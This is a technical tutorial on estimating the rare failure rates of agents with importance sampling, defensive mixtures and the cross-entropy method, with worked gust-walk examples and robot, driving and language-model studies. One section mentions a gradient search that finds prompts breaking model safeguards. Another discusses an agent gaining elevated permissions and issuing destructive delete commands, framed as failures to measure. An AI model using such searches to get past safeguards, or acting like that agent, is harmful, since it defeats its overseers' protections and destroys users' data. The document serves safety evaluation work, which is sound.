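# Estimating the rare failure rates of decision-making agents with importance sampling and multilevel splitting

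## What a failure rate is and why plain simulation cannot measure a small one

Rare-event estimation means measuring the probability of something that almost never happens. For decision-making agents, that event is a failure, such as a walking robot falling over, a driving policy hitting a pedestrian, or a collision-avoidance system letting two aircraft come too close. Developers can run such an agent in a simulator with random gusts, sensor errors and other people's behaviour, and count how many runs fail. Counting works well when one run in a hundred fails. When one run in a million or a billion fails, it mostly produces long series of runs without a failure, which give little more than an upper limit on the failure rate.

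Two families of methods give more precise estimates for the same computer time. Importance sampling changes the probabilities inside the simulator to make failures common, then weights each failing run to correct for the change. Multilevel splitting, as L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin describe it, keeps the probabilities unchanged but clones runs that move towards the rare event and abandons some of those that move away from it.

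The methods are much older than the agents. In the late 1940s physicists wanted to know what share of neutrons would get through a thick radiation shield. Barton, Nakayama and Schruben (2017), in *History of Improving Statistical Efficiency*, put that probability between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰ for an effective shield. *Rare event simulation in radiation transport* points out that so many particles strike a shield that even a tiny fraction getting through can mean an unacceptable dose. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, found the modern importance sampling formula in a report of 14 June 1949 by Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, when users still called the method "quota sampling". The better-known paper by Kahn and Theodore Harris, on particle transmission, comes from a symposium that summer but was not printed until 1951. Queueing theorists later used importance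 sampling to estimate how often a finite queue overflows before it empties, and in the 1980s a team at IBM applied it to fault-tolerant computers that had to be unavailable less than about a millionth of the time.

### The agent, its disturbances and what counts as failure

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward for each step. At each step, the agent (also called a "policy") picks an action based on what it observes. A trajectory is one complete simulated run, including all its states, actions and disturbances.

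A disturbance is any random input that the agent does not choose, such as a gust, an error in a sensor reading or another driver's decision to brake. The tester has to supply a probability distribution for these inputs in normal operation, called the nominal disturbance model and written p. This model can come from expert knowledge or from data (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*). The agent's failure rate depends on p.

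Many agents are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action given the same observation. If the simulator has no other source of chance, the disturbances determine the trajectory, and the survey writes the simulation as a function from a sequence of disturbances to a sequence of states. Failure is a yes-or-no property of the sequence of states. For example, one safety property for aircraft is that two planes never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A trajectory that violates this for a second counts as one failure, as does one that ends in a collision.

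The failure probability μ is the chance that a trajectory drawn under p ends in failure. In principle, one can compute it by summing the nominal probabilities p(τ) of all failing trajectories τ. Because μ is a probability per run, its meaning depends on the length of a run. Barton and colleagues give the example of an aviation requirement that a civil commuter aircraft's probability of catastrophic failure be below 10⁻⁹ for an average flight of about eight hours.

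Since the agent under test stays fixed and only the disturbances vary, it helps to reformulate the decision process with the disturbances as the actions. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an "adversarial" Markov decision process. The states are unchanged, the agent's choices become part of the transition rule, and the reward becomes a measure of risk. Each disturbance has a known nominal probability, and the procedure that selects the disturbances is the adversary. In the driving study that the paper uses as its example, the adversary's actions were the movements of a pedestrian and the noise in the car's sensors, the transition rule included the driving policy and the simulator's physics, and the reward came when the car hit the pedestrian.

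The rearrangement does not change μ, but it lets any method for training an agent train an adversary. It also has a statistical rationale, because importance sampling tends to give more precise estimates the more the tester's variables influence the next state. If the agent is deterministic, its actions have no randomness to alter.

### An example small enough to solve

An agent starts at position 1 on a line of positions numbered 0 to 10. A run ends when the agent reaches position 0, which is recovery, or position 10, which is failure. At each step the agent steers down by one, but with probability 0.2 a gust pushes it up by one instead. The gusts are the disturbances, and the nominal model is that they occur independently at each step with this probability.

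Write h(s) for the probability of eventual failure from position s. A step leads up with probability 0.2 and down with probability 0.8, so

h(s) = 0.2 · h(s+1) + 0.8 · h(s−1), with h(0) = 0 and h(10) = 1.

Some rearranging shows that the increase in h from one position to the next is always four times the increase before it. The ten increases therefore stand in the proportions 1, 4, 16 and so on up to 4⁹, and they have to add up to 1. This gives

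h(s) = (4ˢ − 1)/(4¹⁰ − 1).

From the starting position, μ = 3/(4¹⁰ − 1) = 1/349,525, or about 2.86 × 10⁻⁶. In 1976 Siegmund proved one of the earliest efficiency results for importance sampling on this kind of problem, estimating the probability that a random walk leaves an interval at the upper end. The example is useful because we can check every estimate against the exact answer, which we don't have for any real agent.

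### What counting costs

Plain Monte Carlo runs the agent N times under the nominal model, records 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and takes the average. Each recorded value has mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ). Averaging N independent values divides the variance by N. The relative error, meaning the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value, is therefore

√(μ(1 − μ)/N) / μ = √((1 − μ)/(μN)).

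When μ is small, 1 − μ is close to 1. The expected number of failures is μN, so the relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures. A relative error of 10 per cent requires about a hundred failures, and 1 per cent requires about ten thousand, however rare the failures are. Rarer failures take more simulation to collect.

Solving the formula for the number of runs gives N = (1 − μ)/(με²), where μ is the failure rate and ε is the target relative error. With μ = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 0.1, N is about 10¹¹, the figure that Corso and colleagues give. At a thousand simulated runs a second, estimating the failure rate of a single version of an agent would take a little over three years. The gust example needs about 3.5 × 10⁷ runs for the same precision.

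Published run counts are not always comparable, because authors define relative error differently. Barton and colleagues use half the width of a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is 1.96 standard deviations. For μ = 10⁻⁸, their definition requires about 4 × 10¹⁰ runs, nearly four times the 10¹⁰ required by the definition used here.

Plain simulation needs many runs even when the failure rate is far above one in a billion. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a walking policy for a simulated four-legged robot on uneven ground and estimated its failure rate at 3.58 × 10⁻⁴. They calculated that plain simulation would need about 2,800 runs for each failure, or 280,000 for a hundred. A simulator can manage that many, but developers want to repeat the measurement after every round of training. If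 training works, the failure rate falls each round and the next measurement needs more runs.

A tester who sees no failures in N runs can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability μ is at most about 3/N. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − μ)ᴺ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives μ ≈ 3/N, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications, and credited it to the statistician Hanley.

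The rule is valid, but it takes many runs to support a small bound. Claiming a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ requires three billion runs without a failure. In the gust example, a million runs without a failure would give a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶, just above the true rate, but the chance of seeing no failures in that many runs is only about 6 per cent. The bound also doesn't show where below 3/N the rate lies, because an agent that never fails and an agent with a failure rate of 1/N can both complete N runs without a failure.

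*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several of these bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose a tester splits normal operation into ten equally common types of scenario, gives each a tenth of the N runs, and sees no failures. Each type then has a bound of 30/N, so the average of the bounds is also 30/N, although the N runs taken together justify a bound of 3/N.

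### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

Much work on testing agents aims to find failures rather than measure how often they occur. The survey by Corso and colleagues separates three tasks. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the agent fail. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable failing sequence under p. Failure probability estimation computes μ. An engineer who wants to repair the agent may need only falsification, while the survey links the estimate of μ to acceptance and certification.

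Successful falsification contributes little to an estimate of the failure rate. In the gust example, the most likely failure is nine gusts in a row, with probability 0.2⁹ = 5.12 × 10⁻⁷. This path solves the most-likely-failure problem but accounts for only 18 per cent of μ. Eight other paths reach position 10 with a single step back. Each is less likely than the straight path, but their combined probability is higher, at 6.55 × 10⁻⁷, and longer paths supply the rest. A search method may not find all of these paths. Corso and colleagues warned in 2022 that falsification may settle on a single failure mode, perhaps the first it finds. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) similarly criticises falsification by optimisation or reinforcement learning for usually covering a limited part of the failure space.

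The share of runs in which an adversary makes the agent fail depends on both the agent and the adversary the tester designed, so it isn't the agent's failure rate. The gust agent's true failure rate is one in 349,525, but an adversary that sends a gust at every step makes it fail every time. A tester can produce any share between these two by setting the gust probability between 0.2 and 1.

Adversarial testing cannot reliably rank agents either. If one agent fails only under a disturbance that occurs once in a thousand runs, and another only under a disturbance that occurs once in a billion, a competent adversary still defeats both in every run.

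The robot tests by He and colleagues show the size of the gap in practice. In their simulator, the ground ahead of the robot can take 10,000 shapes, with bumps and hollows of various sizes and positions. A learned model scores each shape for risk, and the test draws the risky ones more often than the nominal model would. In 119,920 of these tests, the original policy failed at least 681 times, a raw share of at least 0.57 per cent. (This count includes only the failures that an improved version of the policy survived, not the runs in which both versions failed.) The corrected estimate for the original policy is 0.036 per cent, about sixteen times lower.

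### Changing the odds and correcting for it

The correction rests on one line of algebra. Let q be the proposal, the altered distribution from which the tester actually draws. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

μ = Σ p(τ) · 1[τ fails] = Σ q(τ) · (p(τ)/q(τ)) · 1[τ fails].

The expression on the right is an average over trajectories drawn from q. Each failing trajectory contributes its importance weight w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ), and every other trajectory contributes zero. For example, a failure that is a thousand times more likely under the proposal q than under p has a weight of 1/1000. To estimate the failure rate, the tester draws N trajectories from q, adds up the weights of those that fail and divides by N.

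For an agent in a simulator, the tester can compute the weight without knowing the transition rule. That rule enters the probability of a trajectory at every step, and for a complex simulator nobody can write it down, but it is the same under p and q, so it cancels. The weight is then the product, over the steps, of each disturbance's nominal probability divided by its probability under the proposal. The adversarial form of the problem therefore lets the tester treat the agent and the simulator as black boxes, as long as the tester controls the disturbances and knows both probabilities.

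The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal gives positive probability to every failing trajectory that can occur under the nominal model. The proposal can exclude trajectories that don't end in failure without biasing the estimate, but testers rarely know in advance which those are, so they usually exclude nothing. He and colleagues mix a small uniform share into their proposal, 1 per cent in the robot's case, so that no shape of ground has probability zero.

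An estimate can be very inaccurate even when the condition holds, as the gust example shows. Only the gust probability in the simulator changes from row to row, and the weights correct for the change each time.

| Gust probability in the simulator | Share of runs that fail | Runs for 10 per cent relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (nominal) | 1 in 349,525 | about 35 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | about 4,200 |
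| 0.8 | 3 in 4 | about 34 |
| 0.9 | 8 in 9 | no number is enough |
| 1.0 | all | no number is enough |

The row for 0.8 swaps the two probabilities, so a gust has probability 0.8 and a calm step 0.2. Each gust multiplies the weight by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 and each calm step multiplies it by 4. Every path from position 1 to position 10 contains exactly nine more gusts than calm steps, so every failing run has the same weight, (1/4)⁹, or about 3.81 × 10⁻⁶. Three quarters of the runs fail on average, so the expected estimate is 0.75 × 3.81 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.86 × 10⁻⁶, the exact answer. Only the share of runs that fail varies between estimates, so the relative error is √(1/(3N)), and about 34 runs bring it to 10%. This is about a million times fewer runs than plain simulation needs, but each run averages about 11 steps instead of fewer than 2, so the number of simulated steps falls by a factor of roughly 160,000.

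Raising the gust probability further, to 0.9, makes the estimate worse. More runs fail, the support condition holds and the estimate is unbiased, but its variance is infinite, which a modest batch of runs might not reveal. Each extra step back and recovery now multiplies a path's weight by (0.2 × 0.8)/(0.9 × 0.1), or about 1.8. Longer paths are rarer in the simulator but carry larger weights, and the variance is infinite because the squares of those weights grow faster than the paths become rare.

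A gust probability of 1 violates the support condition because any path with a calm step becomes impossible. Every run is the same nine gusts with the same weight, 5.12 × 10⁻⁷. The estimates therefore show no spread, but they are too low by a factor of 5.6.

Realistic proposals tend to go wrong somewhere between these cases. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare outputs of language models, uses the term "under-coverage" for a proposal that makes the event frequent but gives too little probability to some of the ways it can happen. The estimate is likely to be too low if the sample includes none of these neglected outcomes, and any that it does include get enormous weights.

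The best possible proposal is q*(τ) = p(τ)/μ for trajectories that fail and zero for all others. This is the failure-conditioned distribution, the nominal model restricted to failing trajectories. Under it every run fails and every weight equals μ, so a single run would give the exact answer, but constructing it this way requires already knowing μ. According to Barton and colleagues, Kahn, Harris and Goertzel (another of the shielding researchers) knew this in 1949, and they also saw that a proposal that only resembles q* can do well. The swapped gusts resemble it closely. All failing paths have the same weight, so they occur in the right proportions to one another, and all the remaining error comes from the quarter of the runs that drop back to position 0.

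## Turning an adversary's search into an unbiased estimate

An adversary that makes an agent fail in most runs has already found at least some of the failures, which is the part of rare-event estimation that takes the most computation. To turn these runs into an estimate of μ, the tester must be able to compute the probability q(τ) of each run under the adversary, and the adversary must give non-zero probability to every failing run that can occur under the nominal model.

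A deterministic worst-case attack returns the same disturbances every time. If the disturbances are continuous, such as wind speeds, the attack puts all its probability on a single point, so it has no density and the ratio p/q is undefined. If they are discrete, such as a gust or no gust at each step, the attack might always choose a gust at every step. The ratio then exists for that sequence, but the attack never produces the other failing runs, so the estimate is too low.

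Starting an optimiser from random points makes the attack random, but nobody can compute q for a realistic optimiser. Many starting points can lead to the same attack, and q would be their total probability.

Searches also tend to stop once they find a failure, which biases an estimate even when the weights are correct. Suppose a tester runs the gust agent under the nominal model until the first failure, on run N, and reports 1/N as the failure rate. This estimate averages about μ · ln(1/μ), or 12.8 times the true rate, because an occasional early failure produces a huge value. The tester therefore has to fix the number of runs in advance. The adversary can still adapt between runs, as long as each run's weight uses the probabilities the tester used to draw that run.

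### Keeping a share of ordinary runs

A defensive mixture repairs the missing probability. Write a(τ) for the adversary's distribution. Before each run, the tester lets the nominal model choose all the disturbances with probability ε, and otherwise leaves them to the adversary. The proposal is then

q(τ) = ε · p(τ) + (1 − ε) · a(τ).

Every run that can occur under p can now occur under q. Since q is at least ε · p, the weight p/q is at most 1/ε. With one ordinary run in ten, no weight exceeds 10. The tester must use the combined q to weight every run, whichever branch produced it, so the adversary's probabilities still have to be computable.

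The limit on the weights also limits the variance. A run's squared contribution averages at most μ/ε, compared with μ in plain Monte Carlo. The mixture therefore needs at most about 1/ε times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo for the same precision, however poor the adversary is.

In the gust example, a gust probability of 0.9 gave an infinite variance. If a tenth of the runs use the nominal probability instead, about 2,200 runs bring the relative error to 10 per cent. The adversary that sends a gust at every step also gives an unbiased estimate when mixed this way, but it produces only the straight path to failure. Every other failing path comes from the ordinary runs and has a weight of 10, so the tester needs about 290 million runs for the same relative error, eight times as many as with no adversary.

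Testers can also mix at every step instead of once per run. In the gust example, the gust probability then becomes 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83, and about 36 runs are enough because 0.83 happens to be close to the swapped probability of 0.8. But the guarantee is much weaker. Each step's weight can be as large as 1/ε, so the weight of a run with T steps can in principle reach (1/ε)ᵀ.

### Choosing where a run starts

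In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) developed a complete method for turning an adversary's search into an estimate and tested it on trained agents. Their tester controls only the initial condition x, such as the shape of a race track or a humanoid robot's starting pose. The tester can neither set nor observe any later randomness in the agent or its surroundings, so the same start can end in failure on one run and not on the next. The probability of failure from start x is written f(x).

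A run from x contributes p(x)/q(x) if it fails and zero otherwise. Its average squared contribution is

Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x))² · f(x) = Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x).

The best proposal makes this sum as small as possible. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ p(x)√f(x))² ≤ (Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x)) · (Σ q(x)).

The last factor is 1 because q is a probability distribution, so no proposal can bring the sum below the left-hand side. The two sides are equal when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x), so this proposal is the best.

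Without the square root, the proposal would match the distribution of starts among failing runs, which is proportional to p(x)f(x). Each failure would then have a weight of μ/f(x), which is very large for the rare failure from an apparently safe start. If every start has some chance of failing, the average squared contribution would be exactly μ, the same as for plain simulation.

Suppose 1 per cent of starts are hard and fail once in a hundred runs, while the other 99 per cent are easy and fail once in a million.

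| Starts drawn in proportion to | Share of runs from hard starts | Runs for 10 per cent relative error |
|---|---|---|
| p (plain simulation) | 1 per cent | about 990,000 |
| p · f | 99 per cent | about 990,000 |
| p · √f | about half | about 39,000 |

When the start determines the outcome, f is always 0 or 1, so √f equals f and the best proposal is again the failure-conditioned distribution. Otherwise, some variance remains even under the best proposal, because the tester cannot influence what happens after the start.

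In practice f is unknown, so the tester uses a learned predictor in its place. The tester draws a start x from p, accepts it with probability f(x)^α, and runs the agent only from accepted starts. With α = 1/2 and a perfect predictor, this gives the best proposal. The weight of a failure is Z/f(x)^α, where Z is the average of f^α over starts drawn from p. Estimating Z takes many draws and predictions, but it doesn't require running the agent, which is the most demanding step.

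An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the prediction is never zero where the agent can fail. Uesato and colleagues suggest trying a larger α if the predictor overestimates the risk and a smaller α if it underestimates the risk.

### Learning from weaker agents

A predictor needs examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. The median humanoid agent in the study failed about once in 110,000 runs, so testing it for as many runs as it was trained on, just under 300,000, would produce fewer than three failures on average.

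Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on runs from the agent's own training, when earlier versions of it failed more often, which they called a continuation approach. They left out the beginning of training, when failures were very frequent, and kept the last 150,000 runs for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. The predictor's inputs were each run's starting conditions, a number for how far training had progressed and, where the training method added random noise to the actions, the amount of noise.

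This works well if the failure probability is the product of two factors, the difficulty of the start and the weakness of the agent. Weaker agents then fail more often, which provides more examples for learning which starts are difficult. Their weakness multiplies every prediction by the same constant, which cancels in the weights. The failure probability won't factor exactly this way, but the approximation explains why the relative sizes of the predictions matter more than their absolute sizes.

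The driving agent drove a car in the racing simulator TORCS, on tracks described by 12 numbers, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The humanoid had to keep standing and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. To check the estimates, the researchers measured the true rates with 5 million plain runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. They counted how many runs each method needed for 95 per cent of its estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true rate.

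| | Plain simulation | Learned proposal | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, rate within a factor of three | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | 14 times |
| Humanoid, rate within a factor of three | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34 times |
| Driving, one failure (median agent) | 1,000 runs | 5 runs | 198 times |
| Humanoid, one failure (median agent) | 110,000 runs | 33 runs | 3,100 times |

(The savings in the last two rows are medians over five agents, so they don't exactly match the ratios of the run counts.)

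Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed much more for finding a failure than for estimating the failure rate. In the two-type illustration, an adversary that always picks hard starts finds a failure in 100 runs on average instead of 9,900, a reduction by a factor of 99. The best proposal for estimating the rate reduces the number of runs by a factor of only about 26, because it must use half its runs on easy starts, which hardly ever fail.

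The search in the study was far more selective than that. It drew 1,000 candidate tracks or 10,000 candidate poses from p, and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. One could treat this search as a proposal, since its density is computable. If a fraction F of starts have a lower predicted risk than start x, the riskiest of n candidates by prediction has density n · p(x) · Fⁿ⁻¹ at x, so the weight is 1/(n · Fⁿ⁻¹). With 1,000 candidates, a failure from a track at the 99th percentile of predicted risk has a weight of about 23. At the 90th percentile the weight is above 10⁴², so in practice such a failure would never turn up. This hardly matters when looking for a single failure, but it ruins an estimate of the rate if a noticeable share of failures comes from such tracks.

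Corrected estimates can also rank agents, which raw adversarial failure shares can't do reliably. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. By the end of the evaluation, 36 of them had never failed in plain simulation, which therefore gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The version chosen using the learned proposal failed less than a third as often as the one chosen using plain simulation. The failure rate did not fall steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor rule.

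### What the predictor can miss

The paper doesn't compare its method with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a proposal to the most dangerous runs of each batch, or with subset simulation, a relative of multilevel splitting. Both normally rely on a score of how close a run came to failing, whereas Uesato and colleagues used only whether it failed. They argued that fitting a cross-entropy proposal to the final humanoid agent would take far more than 300,000 runs.

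That argument holds for a purely binary signal, but these tasks had more to measure. The humanoid fails when its head drops below a set height, so the lowest head height in each run would have been a natural score. It's unclear whether this would have helped, because a robot that falls in one run in 110,000 may look no different from a stable one in the runs where it stays up.

A more serious weakness is that the final agent may fail in ways its predecessors didn't, and Uesato and colleagues say that their approach is insufficient in that case. In one of their experiments, a simpler adversary reran the agent from starts that had caused failures in training. It needed about 10,000 runs to find a failure in the median humanoid agent, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of these starts and still failed from others. The learned predictor did find failures in that agent, so it had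 learned more than which training starts caused failures.

The researchers took the precision of their estimates as evidence that the proposal covered all the ways of failing, since a neglected one would have produced huge weights and a large variance. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an estimator that missed 60 per cent of the failure probability would still be within a factor of three of the truth. The researchers also had a reference estimate from millions of plain runs, which someone testing for a truly rare failure wouldn't have.

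Some features of the method reduce the risk. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate failure probabilities, which is safer than underestimating them. For the humanoid, the predictor compared each start with its 32 nearest neighbours in the training data and gave higher failure probabilities to starts far from the data.

The paper also proposes running plain simulation alongside and reporting its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs, but choosing between two estimates after seeing the outcomes introduces some bias. A defensive mixture that draws half of its starts from the nominal model has roughly the same limit on the number of runs and stays unbiased.

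### A risk score for a walking robot

He and colleagues tested a walking policy on a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2. The policy fails often enough that they could train their risk model on its own runs. The model, which they call a criticality world model, is a small neural network that takes the robot's state, the height of the ground around it and one candidate shape for the ground ahead, and returns a risk score. For training, they labeled the last four steps before a failure as dangerous and all other steps as safe, so the score ranks situations by risk but does not estimate f.

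The test draws a new shape at each step. If the highest score is above 0.3, it normally draws in proportion to the scores, with the 1 per cent uniform share mixed in. Otherwise it draws uniformly. Since the nominal model is uniform over these shapes, this is a defensive mixture at every step. It limits each step's weight to 100, but a run can last 30 steps, so the theoretical limit on a run's weight is 10⁶⁰. He and colleagues warn that products of step weights can become large.

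The main purpose of the work was training. The risk score guided the collection of training data for a specialist policy, which takes over from the original policy when the score is high. The original policy had an estimated failure rate of 3.58 × 10⁻⁴. With the specialist added, the rate fell to 2.43 × 10⁻⁴. A final adjustment lowered the score at which the specialist takes over, and the rate fell to 1.47 × 10⁻⁴, estimated from 120,000 weighted runs. Three rounds of fine-tuning on randomly collected data never brought the rate below 3.57 × 10⁻⁴.

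He et al. do not report checking these rates with plain Monte Carlo, nor do they report any saving in runs. The same number of plain Monte Carlo runs would have produced about 43 failures for the original policy and 18 for the combination, enough to tell the two apart. The Go2 experiment therefore gives little indication of how much the proposal helped.

The same risk score guides the specialist's training, the switch to the specialist, and the choice of test cases. If the score underrates a type of terrain, the specialist gets little practice on it, the original policy stays in control there, and the test rarely samples it. The estimate remains unbiased, but a typical test would miss the failures on that terrain.

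Their test on a physical robot arm, which had to put a banana on a plate, gives more evidence about precision. The risk score guided the choice of starting positions. From 50 weighted trials, He and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 11.15 per cent for the original policy, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.2 to 16.7. At that rate, 50 plain trials would give an interval about 17 percentage points wide instead of 10.5, so matching the weighted estimate's precision would take roughly 140 plain trials. However, they computed the interval by resampling the same 50 trials, so it can't account for failures that didn't occur in any of them.

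### Language models

The same conversion works for text inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often small language models would produce a particular token (a word or part of a word) when given random tokens as input. The models were deterministic, so all the randomness came from the input.

One of their proposals chooses each input token independently, so q is a simple product, and makes a token more likely the more it raises the model's score for the target, as measured by gradients. Another starts from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search algorithm that replaces one token at a time to find prompts that break a model's safeguards. Wu and Hilton used its replacements as suggested moves in a random walk and added a rule for accepting or rejecting each move, so that in the long run the walk visits inputs in proportion to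 p(x) · exp(score/T), where T controls how strongly it favours high scores. The walk's long-run distribution is therefore known up to a constant, unlike the probabilities of the original search.

Wu and Hilton tested models with one, two and four layers on target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and obtained the true values from about 4.3 billion samples per case. With 65,536 model calls per estimate, both proposals beat plain sampling and two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal values. The independent version did better on smaller models and the random walk on larger ones. They concluded that any method of searching for bad inputs can serve as a proposal if the tester can compute the weights. The main limits they named were that the experiments covered only single-token outputs and inputs made of independent tokens.

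Later work has mostly kept the prompt fixed and studied the randomness in how the model samples its responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimates of harmful output as 10,000 unweighted ones for most prompts, but 10,000 unweighted samples are too few to confirm rates much below one in a thousand. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) copy promising partial responses instead of using a proposal distribution, which is a form of splitting.

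*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* estimates the probabilities of much rarer events by training an altered copy of the model to serve as the proposal. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for the copy's training. Individual estimates were still rough. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷.

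The paper is motivated by agents that run code and manage files, but its experiments use single pieces of text from GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. *SCARCE* (2026) comes somewhat closer to deployment by estimating how often a turn of conversation breaks a safety policy across a population of users. As of October 2026, no estimate of this kind appears to have been published for a language-model agent that uses tools to work through a multi-step task.

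In principle, the weights carry over to such an agent. If the tester alters only the model's token probabilities, the tools' response probabilities for a given command are the same under p and q, so they cancel, just as a simulator's transition probabilities do. Finding a signal to guide the proposal is harder. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* discusses an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. It suggests steering towards the delete command alone, which is necessary for the failure but not sufficient. Some samples would then be wasted on runs where the agent lacks the permissions. A signal that favours only some of the ways to delete the data is more dangerous, because it leads the proposal to under-cover the rest. The weight for a long task is also a product of thousands of token-level ratios, so small mismatches at each token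 can compound and make the estimate very unstable.

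## Fitting the proposal with the cross-entropy method

In the gust example, algebra gave a gust probability of 0.8. With a real agent, the tester can't derive the settings this way and may have to set hundreds of probabilities instead of one. The cross-entropy method finds good settings by simulation. The tester chooses a family of proposals with adjustable parameters, and the method repeatedly refits those parameters to the most dangerous runs it has produced so far. Reuven Rubinstein introduced the method in the late 1990s to estimate rare-event probabilities. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn describe it as adaptive importance sampling in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*.

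### From the ideal proposal to a fit on failing runs

The method looks for the member of the family, written q_θ for parameters θ, that comes closest to the ideal proposal q*, the failure-conditioned distribution. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q* ‖ q_θ) = Σ q*(τ) · ln(q*(τ)/q_θ(τ)) = Σ q*(τ) ln q*(τ) − Σ q*(τ) ln q_θ(τ).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it becomes large when q_θ gives very little probability to runs that are common under q*. Only the last term depends on θ. That term, including its minus sign, is the cross-entropy, so the same θ minimises both the cross-entropy and the divergence.

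Substituting q*(τ) = p(τ)/μ for failing runs and zero for all others turns the task into maximising

(1/μ) · Σ p(τ) · 1[τ fails] · ln q_θ(τ).

The unknown μ only scales the expression and does not affect which θ is best, so the tester can look for the closest proposal without knowing μ.

The sum still runs over all possible trajectories. The tester estimates it by importance sampling, drawing N runs from whatever proposal is currently in use and choosing the θ that maximises

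Σᵢ w(τᵢ) · 1[τᵢ fails] · ln q_θ(τᵢ),

where w is the importance weight for the current proposal. This is weighted maximum likelihood. It is the ordinary way of fitting a distribution to data, except that the data are the failing runs and each counts in proportion to its importance weight. For many standard families, including the normal, exponential and binomial distributions, the answer is a simple formula. For a normal distribution, the new mean is the weighted average of the disturbances in the failing runs.

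In the gust example the family has one parameter, the gust probability θ. A run with g gusts and c calm steps has ln q_θ(τ) = g · ln θ + c · ln(1 − θ), and setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives

θ = Σ w·g / Σ w·(g + c), summed over failing runs.

The fitted value is the weighted share of gusts among all steps on failing paths. Under the nominal model, a failing path has 13.89 steps on average, of which 11.44 are gusts. The fitted value therefore approaches 11.44/13.89, or about 0.824, as the number of runs grows.

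The fitted gust probability, θ = 0.824, is slightly above the swapped probability of 0.8 because a failing run must have a gust at position 1, where a calm step would end it in recovery. The family has only one gust probability for all positions, so the fit averages over them. With θ = 0.824, about 34 runs bring the relative error to 10 per cent, the same as with 0.8. A gust probability of about 0.81 gives the smallest variance and needs about 32 runs. Minimising the divergence therefore does not quite minimise the variance, but the difference here is negligible.

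### Raising the threshold in rounds

The fit needs failing runs, and the first round has hardly any. The method gets around this with a continuous safety score, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft, and an easier target in the early rounds. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw N runs from the current proposal, which in the first round is the nominal model or something close to it.
2. Rank the runs by how close they came to failure.
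3. Set an intermediate threshold at the score that the best fraction ρ of runs reached ("best" here means most dangerous). If that score is already beyond the failure threshold, use the failure threshold.
4. Refit θ to the runs that passed the threshold, with their importance weights.

The tester repeats this until the threshold reaches the level that defines failure, then draws a final batch and computes the standard weighted estimate. The survey by Corso and colleagues gives 0.01 to 0.2 as the usual range for ρ. A smaller ρ moves the proposal faster but leaves fewer runs for each fit.

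For the gust agent, a natural score is the highest position a run reaches. The table shows the method with ρ = 0.01 and enough samples per round to make sampling noise negligible.

| Round | Gust probability used | Share of runs that fail | Threshold | Refitted gust probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 in 349,525 | position 4 | 0.453 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 1 in 27 | position 10 | 0.824 |
| 3 | 0.824 | about 4 in 5 | position 10 | 0.824 |

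In the first round, slightly more than 1 per cent of runs reach position 4. Nearly all of them then drift back to 0, so a little under half of their steps are gusts. Fitting the proposal to these runs still makes true failures common in the second round. With 1,000 runs per round, the second fit would use about 37 failing runs, and the fitted value would vary around 0.824.

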